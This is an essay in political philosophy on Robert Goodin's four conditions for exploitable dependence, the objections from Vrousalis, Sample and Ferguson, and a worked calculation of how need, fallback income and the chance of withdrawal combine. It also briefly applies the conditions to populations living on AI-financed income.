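# When dependence can be exploited: need, discretion and the lack of alternatives

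## Goodin's conditions and the argument behind them

A person is exploitable if somebody else could take unfair advantage of them, whether or not anybody does. The political theorist Robert Goodin analysed exploitability in the 1980s, while defending the welfare state against critics who complained that public support makes people dependent. He asked which dependencies leave a person open to exploitation, rather than denying that people depend on the state. He answered with four conditions.

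Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, traces the complaint about welfare dependency from Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984), an attack on American welfare programmes, through Bill Clinton's 1992 promise to break the cycle of welfare dependency, to the Centre for Social Justice, the think tank whose ideas informed Britain's Universal Credit. In 2013 the think tank defined an economically dependent person as someone who relies on state welfare payments to meet basic needs. By that definition, neither a wife who lives on her husband's salary nor an heir who lives on dividends is dependent. Goodin, by contrast, wrote in 1988 that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation" (quoted in Cockburn 2021).

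### A mother living on her son's money

Suppose a woman of eighty-two has no pension or savings. Her son pays her rent and sends her £600 a month for food and medicine. He is the provider, meaning the person, firm or state that supplies what somebody else lives on, and she is the dependent. She would be in serious trouble within weeks if the money stopped.

Calling her vulnerable means that she is susceptible to harm. Lotz, citing Goodin, understands harm broadly, as a setback to someone's welfare or significant interests. Some of the mother's vulnerability, such as the risk of falling on the stairs, has nothing to do with her son. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) calls this absolute vulnerability and distinguishes it from relational vulnerability. He imagines people stuck at different depths in a pit, where mudslides hit the deepest hardest. We can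 fully describe the trouble of a man at the bottom without mentioning anyone else. But if someone higher up has a rope that would be easy to throw and easy to climb, that person has power over him, because whether he suffers in the next mudslide depends on what they decide to do.

The mother is in the second position with respect to her son. In a note to his 1985 book, reproduced in *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on a blog about global ethics, Goodin observes that talk of dependence points to harms that come through other people's inaction. This matters for everything to do with income, since the son can ruin his mother just by no longer paying.

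Exploiting someone is a further step beyond being able to exploit them. Ferguson's thesis on exploitation starts from the ordinary-language claim that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, so a theory of exploitation has to explain both the taking of advantage and the unfairness. If the son tells his mother that the money will stop unless she breaks with a friend he dislikes and cleans his house every week for nothing, most people would say that he exploits her. But unfairness is hard to define in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke thought the just price was the market price at the place of sale, and so saw no injustice in a merchant charging much more for corn in a Dunkirk near famine than in a normally supplied Ostend. Many readers will disagree with him. Asking about exploitability first lets us postpone that dispute, because we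 can find out whether the son is able to exploit his mother without settling what he might fairly ask in return for £600 a month.

Exploitability is closely related to domination, which in the republican tradition of political thought means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A mother who depends on a kind son may be both exploitable and dominated. The danger in exploitation is that he will gain unfairly from her dependence, whereas domination is a concern even if he never does, because she still lives at his discretion.

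### The four conditions

Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), gave four conditions that jointly make a dependency exploitable, and he came back to them in *Reasons for Welfare* (1988). In a form that one can apply to a real arrangement, they are these:

1. Asymmetry of power. The provider can hurt the dependent by ending the relationship much more than the dependent can hurt the provider.
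2. Need. Losing the supply would seriously damage the dependent's vital interests.
3. Sole source. The dependent can get the supply from no one else at a bearable cost.
4. Discretionary control, or discretion for short. The provider is effectively free to withhold the supply, reduce it or attach conditions to it.

On discretionary control, Cockburn cites page 196 of the 1985 book and page 173 of the 1988 book.

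Goodin claims that a dependency can be exploited only if all four conditions hold together, so a reformer can prevent exploitation through that dependency by removing any one of them. The easiest way to assess this claim is to change the mother's circumstances one at a time.

Suppose she looks after her son's three small children while he works, and he could not pay anyone else to do it. He can still cut her off, but he would lose his job if she stopped, which weakens his threat and removes the asymmetry. Or suppose she discovers that she is entitled to a state pension that covers her rent, food and medicine, and she now spends the son's £600 on theatre tickets. She would be sorry to lose it, but no vital interest is at stake. Or she might have a daughter who is able and willing to pay the same amount, so that the son is no longer her sole source. Finally, the son might put money into a trust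 that requires the trustees to pay her £600 a month, with no power to vary it. He is still wealthy, she still needs the money, and there may be nobody else who would help her, but he can't use the payments to bargain with her because he no longer decides whether she gets them.

These four repairs differ in whether they also give her a fallback, meaning something to live on if the provider stopped supplying her. The pension and the daughter do, but the trust does not. If the trustees lose the capital in a market crash, she goes hungry, although nobody has exploited her. Goodin's conditions concern the risk that a provider will use the dependent's position against her, and an arrangement free of that risk can still fail for other reasons.

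Many later writers give three conditions where Goodin gave four. Vrousalis, for example, leaves out asymmetry of power. He writes that one person is relationally vulnerable to another when the first lacks something he needs to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second has discretion to withhold it. He credits Goodin with the view that a person is exploitable "if and only if" these three conditions hold.

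The most likely reason the three-condition list omits asymmetry is that it seems redundant, but the other three conditions can hold in both directions at once. Suppose I need water, you own the only well in the valley, and you are free to refuse me. You then have power over me. But if I own the only field, you need what it grows, and I am free to refuse you, the three conditions hold in the other direction too. Neither of us can press the other very hard, because the other could refuse in return. Asymmetry separates this case from the ordinary one, in which a thirsty traveller has nothing the well-owner needs.

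Vrousalis doesn't list one-sided dependence as a separate condition because his definition of economic power already requires it. He is writing about economic exploitation, and he stipulates that one party has economic power over another only if the first is wealthier. Two parties can't each be wealthier than the other, so economic power in his sense never runs both ways. He remarks that Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, with roughly equal fortunes, have none over each other. Without that stipulation, his three conditions are a weaker test than Goodin's. Goodin had reason to treat mutual dependence separately, because a list that condemned every marriage would be a poor guide to policy on pensions. Cockburn lists him among the theorists for whom an ideal interdependence may imply equality and reciprocity. Vrousalis cites Goodin's 1985 book for the idea that some vulnerabilities, mostly reciprocal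 over the course of a life, are part of what makes love and affection good.

Vrousalis also doubts that discretion is necessary, because a person could be forced to exploit someone else. This is one of several objections to how the conditions fit together, and it doesn't change their content.

### The responsibility underneath

The conditions describe only when a provider can exploit. To explain why a provider should refrain, and why anybody else should care, Goodin relies on a principle about responsibility, and most of *Protecting the Vulnerable* is an argument for it. The principle is that if A's interests are vulnerable to B's actions and choices, B has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the strength of that responsibility depends on how much B can affect them.

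A special responsibility is one that a person has towards particular people, rather than towards everyone alike. Almost everybody accepts that such responsibilities exist. *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (Goodin, 1985, *American Political Science Review*) gives families, friends, clients and compatriots as examples of the people to whom they are owed. The usual explanation is that people take these responsibilities on themselves, as when a lawyer agrees to act for a client or a husband makes a vow. On that view, a person has special responsibilities only to the limited range of people they have made commitments to.

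Goodin challenges the view that responsibility comes from consent by using cases that it explains badly. In one, a seriously injured man tells a stranger, the only other person there, to call an ambulance. The stranger has not promised or agreed to help, but according to *The Stranger Ethic*, an essay on the same blog, Goodin holds that the stranger has special responsibilities to the injured man because the man depends on him. Children are a harder case for the consent view. Somebody must look after them, and *Parental Responsibility*, a companion piece, quotes Goodin's remark that society determines who it will be. It is usually the biological parents, but not always. Whoever has the job, the duties come from the child's vulnerability.

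Goodin thinks that even when people consent to a relationship, as in marriage, their consent explains how it began but not what they owe each other within it. In his view, spouses owe each other care because each has let his or her money, feelings and safety depend partly on the other.

Goodin argues that if vulnerability is the source of the responsibilities everybody already accepts, it creates responsibilities wherever it occurs. Far more people are vulnerable to what we do, individually or collectively, than we have ever made promises to. He concludes that the welfare state is a fitting way to meet some of these wider responsibilities. In the publisher's summary of *Protecting the Vulnerable*, the conclusion is that state welfare services are morally on a par with what we do for family and friends.

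A critic could accept that vulnerability explains the stranger's duty to telephone but deny that it explains every special duty, on the grounds that promises and vulnerability are separate sources of obligation and either is enough. Goodin needs vulnerability to explain all special duties for his theory of responsibility as a whole. To judge providers, we need only accept that vulnerability is one source of such duties, because a provider on whom someone's living depends is well inside the range of cases where vulnerability clearly counts.

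The principle makes responsibility proportional to vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes Goodin's point that references to vulnerability always imply two further references, to what someone is vulnerable to and to whom. We need to know both before we can say who is responsible and for how much. The blog gives its own example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to resuscitate him falls more heavily on the nurse in row nine than on the philosopher beside him who has never learned how. Similarly, the mother's son has a heavy responsibility for her food, because his choices determine whether she eats, and a light one for her arthritis, which he can do little about.

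The second consequence is that a bargain does not cancel responsibilities to a dependent party. Goodin says these responsibilities "both precede and constrain any bargain" between the two (p. 39, quoted in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*). A son who has driven a hard bargain with his mother cannot justify it by saying that she signed. She signed because she needed the money, and he already had a duty to protect the interest he was bargaining over. This is also why exploiting a dependent strikes most people as worse than ordinary sharp dealing, since the dependence that makes the exploitation possible also creates the duty to protect.

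### Relying on the state and relying on the family

In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin (1985) applied these ideas to proposals by governments of the time to cut public provision in the name of self-reliance. His reply has four steps.

Goodin begins by distinguishing relying on assistance from merely receiving it. People rely on assistance when they have arranged their lives so that they would be badly off without it. A surgeon who receives a public child allowance may not notice when a payment is late, but the mother relies on her £600. Counting the people who receive state payments therefore does not establish how many depend on them, and only reliance raises the question of exploitation.

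Next he considers what people would live on without state support. Few would live on their own efforts, since those who need support are disproportionately old, ill, very young or caring for someone who is. They would turn to relatives, so the "self-reliance" that politicians then advocated amounted to reliance on families. Cockburn finds the same result in the American reforms of the 1990s, where Lawrence Mead's policies for promoting self-reliance in practice made people dependent on their families again. Voters were therefore choosing between dependence on the state and dependence on families.

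The remaining steps compare families with the state. Goodin says that families necessarily have discretionary control over the resources their members need. State administrators need not have it if claimants have welfare rights, which are legal entitlements to a benefit for anyone who meets published criteria. For example, once an official accepts that a claimant is seventy and has lived in the country long enough, the official has no further choice to make about the pension. Goodin concludes that being vulnerable to one's family is morally more objectionable than relying just as heavily on the state.

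The phrase "equally heavy" makes this a controlled comparison. If the mother received the same £600 from a pension office, she would need it as much and have as few alternatives. The asymmetry of power would be, if anything, worse, because a state can ruin her without any official noticing. The only condition removed is discretion, since the office cannot choose whether to pay her. That is enough to make the office the safer provider on Goodin's test, which requires all the conditions to hold before dependence can be exploited. Someone who judged providers by their size would prefer the son.

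Goodin claims that families "necessarily" have discretion over the support they give. The best argument for this is that a household shares one budget among people whose needs change from week to week, so somebody has to decide how to divide it, and no outsider could write the rules in advance. Some legislatures have required adult children to support their parents. But a parent who can go to court for a fixed monthly sum has something very like a welfare right against her son, and he still decides what a court cannot fix, such as how promptly he pays and how he speaks to her when he does. Goodin makes a weaker claim about officials, that they need not have discretion, which leaves open how much they have in any actual benefits office.

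State support does not always free women from dependence on their families. Cockburn cites the political theorist Carole Pateman, who pointed out that many women had to choose between depending on a patriarchal family and depending on a paternalistic welfare state. Pateman also noted that the state had often included women only as men's wives. A benefit that reaches a woman through her husband leaves him with the discretion that the entitlement was supposed to remove.

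Private charity, like the family, leaves help to the giver's discretion. A donor may choose whom to help and may stop giving. If the recipient could demand the money, it would no longer be a gift. Charity can also come with terms, such as church attendance or proof of sobriety, that a hungry person is in no position to refuse. *Reasons for Welfare* argues that the welfare state is best justified as a way to protect needy people from exploitation by those with discretionary control over resources they require. The book offers this as a defence of a minimal welfare state, which a reader can accept without wanting an equal society or any other larger programme of the left.

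In his article for the *American Political Science Review*, Goodin holds that the welfare state can satisfy the criteria of a morally acceptable dependency relationship and that more individualized responses, such as help from a relative or a donor, do not. Read alongside the two books, these criteria amount to requiring that at least one of the four conditions fail. A system of welfare rights meets this standard by removing discretion. People remain dependent under such a system, but Goodin did not want to abolish dependency. In a line that Cockburn quotes from the end of the 1985 book, he calls total independence "an illusory ideal".

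### Populations that live on AI production

Here, an AI-supported population means people whose living comes mainly from transfers or services financed by AI production, not from their own labour. The word "mainly" preserves the distinction between relying on a payment and receiving one. An electrician who earns a full wage and also gets a yearly dividend from an AI fund receives the dividend but does not rely on it. If she loses her wage and needs the dividend to buy food, she relies on it, even if the amount has not changed.

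Such support could take several forms. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets, such as shares. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for dividends or public services. The provider might be a government that taxes AI companies, the managers of a fund, or a company that supplies medical advice and schooling directly. Providers can also be dependents. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay wrote of "nested dependencies", as when a child depends on a parent who depends on the state. Similarly, a government that paid every household from taxes on three AI firms would itself depend on those firms.

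Goodin's conditions are relevant to these arrangements because they concern the terms of a dependency, not the kind of provider or the size of the payment. Cockburn applies the point about discretion to UBI: if nobody decides who gets the payment, administrators lose their immediate power over recipients, and recipients who could live without a job can bargain harder with employers. But they can bargain only if employers want their labour. Goodin was defending welfare states in which most adults worked at some point and wages supplied much of the tax, so claimants as a group had something to withhold. People whose labour nobody needs are more like the mother before she began minding the grandchildren, and a right to the payment may have to protect them without the help of bargaining power.

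## What the test proves, and how the conditions combine

The four conditions describe what a provider could do to a dependent, so an arrangement can meet all four without anyone having been exploited. Exploitability is therefore easier to establish than exploitation. Someone reviewing a pension scheme can judge whether it is exploitable from its rules and its members' circumstances, before anyone has misbehaved. To accuse the managers of exploitation, the reviewer would need evidence of what they took from members and a view about which terms are unfair. Goodin gave his view in a 1987 essay, *Exploiting a Person and Exploiting a Situation*, which Ferguson (2013) examines at length in *The Paradox of Exploitation*.

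### Playing for advantage

Goodin distinguishes two meanings of "advantage", bargaining power and the benefit that someone gets from a dealing. A person with bargaining power exploits only when they use it to extract a benefit, and only if the situation, or their use of it, is unusual. Someone who hands out advertising leaflets at the gate of a concert exploits the concert, because the audience came for the music. That may be harmless, but Goodin thinks that exploiting a person is always wrong to some degree, because it means using them unfairly. He therefore has to explain what makes it unfair.

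He rejects several explanations of exploitation. If coercion explained it, exploitation would be no different from theft. A lack of reciprocity can't explain it either, since gifts also lack reciprocity. Manipulation is deliberate and hidden, but some people exploit others openly or without meaning to. Using another person isn't enough either, because the butcher and the baker use each other every day. If I sheltered from the sun in a large spectator's shadow without asking him, I would not be exploiting him. Harm can't explain exploitation because in many of the most troubling cases the exploited person ends up better off than with no deal.

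On Goodin's own account, to exploit people is to go on "playing for advantage" against them when the situation makes that inappropriate. In ordinary trade, each side tries to get the best terms and expects the other to do the same. Goodin describes four kinds of case in which it is wrong to treat a dealing as that sort of contest:

- The other person has renounced playing for advantage.
- The other person is no match for you.
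- The other person is unfit or unable to play at all.
- Your advantage comes from the other person's grave misfortune.

The mother who lives on her son's £600 a month could fit several of these. She doesn't haggle with him, she would lose if she tried, and his advantage comes from her poverty.

Goodin holds that all four are instances of the same wrong, failing to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. Michael Otsuka, in a comment that Ferguson reports, doubts the case of renunciation. A robber baron might give up his cut-throat tactics but keep his fortune, and it is hard to see why his competitors should then go easy on him. The natural reply is that the baron isn't vulnerable. This supports Goodin's claim that vulnerability explains the wrong, but it makes renunciation a poor sign of vulnerability. We object to driving a hard bargain with a trusting spouse because she has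 lowered her defences and can be hurt.

### Exploitation where a condition fails

Vrousalis defines exploitation as using someone's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit from them. He does not mention unfairness in the definition.

In a footnote, he doubts that discretion is necessary, since A might be forced to exploit B, but he gives no example. Suppose a council pays a charity to run a hostel, and the contract obliges the charity to evict any resident who refuses to clean council offices for nothing. The hostel manager hates the rule but has no discretion to waive it, and the residents still seem exploited.

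The best reply is that the discretion lies with the council, which wrote the rule and could change it. Someone applying the test should therefore look for whoever can change the terms, who may not be the person handing over the supply. This reply is weaker where nobody can change the terms. *Exploitation* (Vrousalis 2018) presents the Marxist complaint that capitalists must treat workers merely as sources of profit to survive as capitalists. If competition holds every employer in a town to the same miserable wage, none of them has a choice about it. Goodin could reply that a legislature can usually change the rules under which employers compete, and so has discretion over the wage. If no legislature could, Vrousalis would have a real counterexample, a case of exploitation that the test does not identify.

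The sole-source condition raises a similar problem about groups. Vrousalis imagines three thugs who could overpower a man together but not alone. One of them threatens the man with an attack by all three, takes his money and keeps it all. The thug acts alone but uses the power of the group. Vrousalis argues that a single employer can likewise exploit a worker who is free to leave for another employer, because employers as a class control access to work. He adds that the members of such a class need common interests and some way to stop individuals from breaking ranks. If the mother had two sons who had agreed that neither would pay her unless she obeyed them both, she would in effect have one source of income, unless either son might break the agreement.

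Vrousalis adapts a harder case for the need condition from the economist John Roemer. Two people each own a plot of land that yields a decent living without any work. One plot would yield far more if somebody worked it. Its owner offers the other landowner a job there for slightly more than he already has, and he accepts. The owner does no work and keeps the much larger remainder. Roemer and Vrousalis both call this exploitation, although the worker could have refused and lived decently. Vrousalis thinks the same could happen to people with a basic income.

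If they are right, people can be exploited without being in need. But the owner has little power over the worker, who would go home if the owner asked for anything humiliating or lengthened the day by two hours. When a condition fails, the provider can no longer use the threat of loss to make the dependent accept harsh terms, though he may still get an unfairly large share of a deal that the other side is free to decline. Preventing unequal shares requires a theory of fair distribution as well as Goodin's test.

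### Does the duty to protect ask too much?

Ruth Sample (*Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong*, 2003) agrees with Goodin that vulnerability matters but rejects the consequentialism behind his account, the view that the consequences of our choices are what ultimately matters. One of her objections, as Ferguson presents them, is that a consequentialist will struggle to explain why we owe more to those close to us than to strangers. Ferguson notes that Goodin devoted much of his 1985 book to this difficulty.

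Another concerns deals from which both sides gain. Suppose the son will pay his mother only if she cleans his house every week for nothing else in return. She is better off with this deal than with no money, so it is not obvious why a consequentialist would object to it. Ferguson credits Sebastian Köhler with a good answer, that a consequentialist can value more than one thing. Goodin can count how people get their welfare as well as how much they have, so he can judge a smaller gain without exploitation better than a larger one with it. The mother also loses compared with the deal the son should have offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) makes the same point about mutually beneficial exploitation in general.

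Sample's objection that Goodin's view demands too much is more damaging. If we must protect whoever is vulnerable to our choices, she argues, we have an "enormous moral debt to countless unknown others". Goodin had tried to forestall this objection in his 1985 book by arguing that people near to us in space and time will usually be more vulnerable to us than people far away. Sample answers that modern communications let us find out who is starving, and even match organ donors with patients, anywhere in the world. Her argument is stronger, because Goodin's limit depends on how hard it is to help at a distance, and that difficulty has been shrinking.

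Sample's complaint matters less when we are judging providers. She holds that exploitation is interacting with someone for advantage in a way that degrades them or fails to respect their value, for example by neglecting what they need to live well. On her account, we owe this respect to people we choose to deal with. A provider is already dealing with the dependent, so the son and the pension office owe respect on both her view and Goodin's. Her complaint does weaken Goodin's further claim that everyone must do whatever they can to stop anybody from exploiting the vulnerable. A more modest version would give that duty to those with authority over the arrangement, such as legislators and trustees.

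Vrousalis has a different objection to the duty to protect. Suppose a killer is after you, and I can save you only by hiring you in my factory on a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis argues that I protect you by exploiting you, so my wrong can't consist in failing to protect you. But if I really could not have offered better terms, as "only" implies, it is doubtful that I took unfair advantage of you, and Sample makes an exception for similar deals. If I could easily have paid a decent wage, I protected your life but neglected other interests of yours that depended equally on me. Goodin's principle covers those interests too.

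### The reckless driver and the missing theory of fairness

Ferguson thinks that Goodin and Sample both ask whether a person is vulnerable or in need, but leave out the essential questions of how the person came to be so and who was entitled to what beforehand. He tests Goodin's account with a driver going home in a rainstorm. The driver can take a quicker rural road, with a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck in the mud, or a longer road that is sure to be passable. He knows that a farmer lives by the rural road and that, if Goodin is right, she would have to rescue him. He takes the rural road and gets stuck.

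If the farmer profits from rescuing the driver, she exploits him. Ferguson argues that if she rescues him without profit, he has exploited her, because he used her sense of duty to get a cheap rescue from a risk he chose to run. If Goodin accepts both judgements, either the farmer or the driver must exploit the other whatever they do. If he denies that the driver exploits the farmer, his theory leaves out a plain case of free riding.

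A companion case, which Ferguson directs at Sample, illustrates the problem with numbers. One person may choose between a certain $50 and a gamble with equal chances of $100 and nothing, while the other has to take the $50. Afterwards, the poorer of the two works for the richer. If the first person gambles and the poor have no protection, each person's expected total is $55.50. If a rule requires anyone who employs another to leave them with at least $10, an expected $2.50 moves from the person who had no chance to gamble to the person who did, raising the gambler's expected total to $58 and lowering the other person's to $53.

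Goodin could reply by applying his four conditions to the farmer. She stands to lose an hour and some diesel. No vital interest of hers depends on the driver, so he can't exploit her in the sense of the 1985 book, however badly he has behaved. She can exploit him, because he is stranded at night with nobody else to call. Ferguson also allows that she may perhaps recover her costs, as long as she makes no profit.

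This reply answers the charge that one of them must exploit the other, but it leaves the farmer with the burden of other people's gambles. If twenty drivers a month gambled this way, she would have a serious grievance. Forbidding the gambles would not be sensible either, because, as Ferguson points out, a ban would also rule out prudent risks, such as a 99 per cent chance of $500 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. A compromise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Serena Olsaretti's point that being responsible for a misfortune doesn't settle how much of the burden one should bear. On this view, the farmer might charge a reckless driver more than an unlucky one, but she could not demand his car. Goodin would have to give up the claim that the source of vulnerability never matters, though he could still claim that no source makes it acceptable to exploit someone.

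Ferguson's own theory in the thesis goes much further, counting a deal as exploitative only if an earlier, unrepaired violation of property rights weakened the victim's bargaining position. By that standard, a son could not exploit his mother, whatever he demanded, if she was poor through bad luck alone. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Matt Zwolinski, for instance, describes a traveller stranded in the desert through his own poor planning, whose rescuer demands everything he owns. Zwolinski judges the demand exploitative because of its terms, regardless of what led up to it.

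Ferguson is still right that establishing a charge of exploitation requires some standard of fairness, and finding one is difficult. Suppose a lost hiker who values his life at $1 million buys a bottle of water for $1,000 from someone to whom it is worth almost nothing. The hiker receives 99.9 per cent of the total gain. If fairness meant dividing the gain equally, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, which is absurd. But the hiker is plainly at the seller's mercy, whatever the fair price of the water.

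### Which vulnerabilities count

Richard Arneson objects that accounts based on vulnerability condemn too much. As Vrousalis puts the objection in his 2018 survey, these accounts seem to imply that a surgeon who earns well from my bad liver and a gardener who profits from the state of my patio both exploit me.

Goodin's test doesn't have this result if we distinguish exploitability from exploitation. Nobody's vital interests depend on a patio. Liver patients in a large city can usually find another surgeon. If only one surgeon is within reach and she is free to turn patients away, they are exploitable. A medical regulator would have reason to worry about that, but she still doesn't exploit her patients by charging her ordinary fee.

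Other philosophers have tried to state more exactly how vulnerable a victim must be. In *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause*, Liberto (2014) reports Mikhail Valdman's view that wrongful exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse the offer. She considers this too narrow and Alan Wertheimer's rival view too broad. Wertheimer compares the actual price with the price a competitive market would produce if neither side could take special unfair advantage of the other's situation. Liberto proposes her own vulnerability clause, using Marilyn Frye's account of oppression to guide what it includes and excludes.

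Valdman's phrase applies to much the same cases as need and sole source together. The mother can't reasonably refuse her son's terms, since she would go hungry and nobody else would feed her. The worker with a decent plot of his own could reasonably refuse, so Valdman would disagree with Vrousalis about him. Harder cases lie between these two, such as a woman who could escape a bad landlord only by moving two hours away from the sister she nurses. Goodin's test is also imprecise in such cases, because someone must judge whether the hardship of leaving is bearable. But the dispute affects few of the people for whom the test matters most. Someone with no other income and no prospect of any is vulnerable on all three accounts.

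### A provider who never abuses the position

Suppose that the son pays his mother on the first of every month, asks for nothing in return and never will. Goodin has no complaint about his conduct, because the son is doing what the duty to protect requires. Any reason to change the arrangement comes from the risk that she will later be treated worse. The son might remarry or fall ill, and whoever then managed his money might be less kind. The strength of that reason depends on how likely such events are and how badly they would hurt her.

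Republican political theorists think something is already wrong. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), and Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), both define domination as subjection to another's arbitrary power, though they differ over what makes power arbitrary. According to Vrousalis, Pettit holds that power is arbitrary if it fails to track the interests of the person subject to it. This would clear the son if it applied only to how he behaves, since he tracks his mother's interests very well. But he does so because he wants to, and she could not make him. Republicans object to her lack of control, which his kindness does not change.

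For Lovett, power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain its use. This is close to Goodin's condition of discretion. By Lovett's definition, the son's power is arbitrary, but the power of a pension office that follows published criteria is not. His definition is also easier to check than Pettit's, because we can look for rules without first agreeing on what people's interests are. It works less well when the rules are bad. Suppose a statute stops the pension of anyone who joins a demonstration, and officials apply it to the letter. Their power over pensioners is not arbitrary in Lovett's sense, though Pettit could say that it fails to track the pensioners' interests. Goodin would look at the legislature, which was free to include this rule and so has discretion even if the officials have none.

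Vrousalis rejects the republican definition, chiefly because he knows of no satisfactory account of arbitrariness. He thinks that lovers have power over each other, and parents over their children, without dominating them, and that domination requires using power disrespectfully. In his 2018 survey, he distinguishes the two by the reasons the weaker party acts on. A good doctor gets patients to act for the sake of their health, while a bully gets people to act because of what he could do to them. The son who pays and asks for nothing is like the doctor in this respect, so he doesn't dominate his mother. Vrousalis defines exploitation as gaining by dominating others, so the son doesn't exploit her either.

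It may be hard to tell that we are dealing with such a son. Vrousalis notes that a playground bully can take advantage of his power without exercising it, because other children do what he wants before he does anything. The mother might drop the friend her son dislikes without his ever mentioning it, stop telling him when she disagrees, or offer to clean. He would then benefit from her dependence, perhaps innocently. Vrousalis accepts that people can exploit without knowing it. His example is a buyer who gets a coat very cheaply from a starving man whom he takes for an eccentric millionaire. Ferguson later adopted a definition on which exploiters must believe, or at least ought to have believed, that their gains wrong the other person, which would excuse an innocent buyer or son. Either way, if a provider has never made a threat, that is weak evidence that its dependents feel free to displease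 it.

Goodin and the republicans will usually recommend the same change to an arrangement, which is to take the decision away from the provider. They disagree when the risk of abuse is tiny. Goodin's reason for acting weakens as the risk falls, so at some point the change is no longer worth its drawbacks. A republican still objects that one person lives at another's discretion, and will accept greater drawbacks to end that.

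### A calculation

Goodin states his conditions as if each either holds or doesn't, but in practice they hold to different degrees. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how these degrees combine. It does not come from Goodin or his critics.

Suppose a provider demands something other than money from a household, such as unpaid work or silence about a grievance. Let G be the household's yearly income with the supply, and A its fallback, the yearly income it would have without it. Let p be the chance that the provider withdraws the supply if the household refuses. Assume the value of income to the household rises with the natural logarithm of that income, written ln. Losing half its income is then equally bad for a rich or a poor household, so losing £1,000 is worse for a poor one.

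If the household complies, it has ln G minus the burden of what it is asked to do. If it refuses, it can expect (1 − p) × ln G + p × ln A. It will comply as long as the first quantity is at least as large as the second, so the heaviest burden it will bear is

p × (ln G − ln A).

The last column of the table translates each burden into the share of income whose loss would be equally bad.

| Situation | G | A | p | Heaviest burden | Equivalent loss of income |
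|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little other income, and refusal always brings withdrawal | £24,000 | £6,000 | 1 | 1.39 | 75% |
| The household has a further £24,000 of its own | £48,000 | £30,000 | 1 | 0.47 | 38% |
| The fallback is £20,000 | £24,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Refusal brings withdrawal one time in ten | £24,000 | £6,000 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Refusal never brings withdrawal | £24,000 | £6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

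In the first two rows the provider controls the same £18,000 a year, but the household with its own income will put up with only about a third as much. The size of a payment is therefore a poor guide to how far a provider can press the people who receive it. The better-off household still isn't safe, because it would put up with something as bad as losing more than a third of its income.

The second row also shows that need and fallback overlap. The extra £24,000 makes the supply less urgent and is also part of what the household would live on if the supply stopped. Both effects enter the formula through the ratio of G to A. An assessor who counts the same savings under both need and alternatives will overestimate how safe the household is. As the fallback approaches zero, the burden rises without limit. At a fallback of £600 it is 3.69, and the household would accept almost anything.

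A dependent's power to retaliate lowers p. If the mother looks after her grandchildren and her son would lose his job if she stopped, he is less likely to carry out his threat to cut her off. If the chance falls from 1 to 0.5, the heaviest burden she will bear halves, from 1.39 to 0.69 on the figures in the first row. A law against withdrawal also lowers p, so asymmetry of power and discretion overlap, much as need and fallback do. Because the formula multiplies p by the loss, the burden is zero if either is zero, which fits Goodin's claim that removing one condition is enough. Partial repairs also reinforce each other. With a fallback of £20,000 and a p of 0.1, the burden is only 0.02.

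Only withdrawal that results from the refusal counts towards p. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the money will stop whatever the household does, and refusing raises the chance to 40 per cent. The provider can use only the difference, so p is 0.1. The household has good reason to fear the other 30 per cent, but it can't reduce that risk by obeying.

In the case of the kind son, p can mean two things. If it is a forecast of what he will do, it is 0, and the calculation gives no cause for concern. If it is the chance that he would follow through once he had decided to press his mother, it may be close to 1. If she shares the forecast, it predicts what she will put up with this year. But exploitability depends on what he could do, so anyone judging an arrangement that has to outlast its present provider's goodwill should use the higher figure.

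The result is a ceiling on what the provider can get by threatening to withdraw, not a prediction of what he will ask for. The test also doesn't detect every unfair bargain. For the worker with his own plot of land, G is barely higher than A and the ceiling is close to zero, even though the landowner takes nearly all of the gain from the worker's labor.

How much people will put up with also depends on what they believe p to be. Suppose a benefits office has no power to punish complaints, but one claimant in ten thinks complaining would certainly end her payments. Those claimants will act as if p were 1 and put up with as much as they would if the office had that power. A legal right to a payment protects people from this pressure only if they know they have the right and trust the office to honour it.

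## Judging whether need is acute

The mother who lives on her son's money would be in trouble within weeks if he stopped paying. Most dependents are harder to judge, because they have some savings, some other income and some spending they could cut. An assessor can gauge how acute their need is by asking what share of their living the provider supplies, how soon they would feel its loss, how badly it would hurt them and whether they could recover.

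### Share, time and damage

It is best to measure a payment as a share of the recipient's essential spending. Suppose a retired couple need £2,000 a month for rent, food, heating and medicine. They get £1,500 from a state fund and £500 from a private pension, so the fund covers three quarters of their essential spending. Surveys of who receives a payment don't measure this share. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), the American central bank's report on its yearly household survey, found that 57 per cent of adults had some income from a source other than work, and 27 per cent had Social Security, the federal old-age and disability benefit. But some of these people could have paid for their essentials without that income.

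The time before the loss bites depends on savings and on whatever income would continue:

months = savings ÷ (essential monthly spending − continuing income)

If the couple have £4,500 in the bank, they can last three months without the fund. If their private pension were £1,500 a month instead of £500, the same savings would last nine months. When someone depends on a supplier for a good rather than for money, their stock of that good matters more than their savings. A diabetic with two weeks' insulin and no other supplier will run out in two weeks, however rich she is.

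The number of months means little until we compare it with the time needed to put things right. If an appeal against a wrongly stopped payment takes five months, the couple will run out of money two months before they win.

The severity of the harm depends partly on how much money is at stake, but even a small loss can do permanent damage. A family that falls behind with the rent may be evicted, and a farmer may have to sell the tractor he would need to start again. Paying the arrears later does not undo either loss. The prospect of irreversible harm also gives a provider more power, because a dependent who suspects that a threat is a bluff can't risk testing it.

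### How long savings would last

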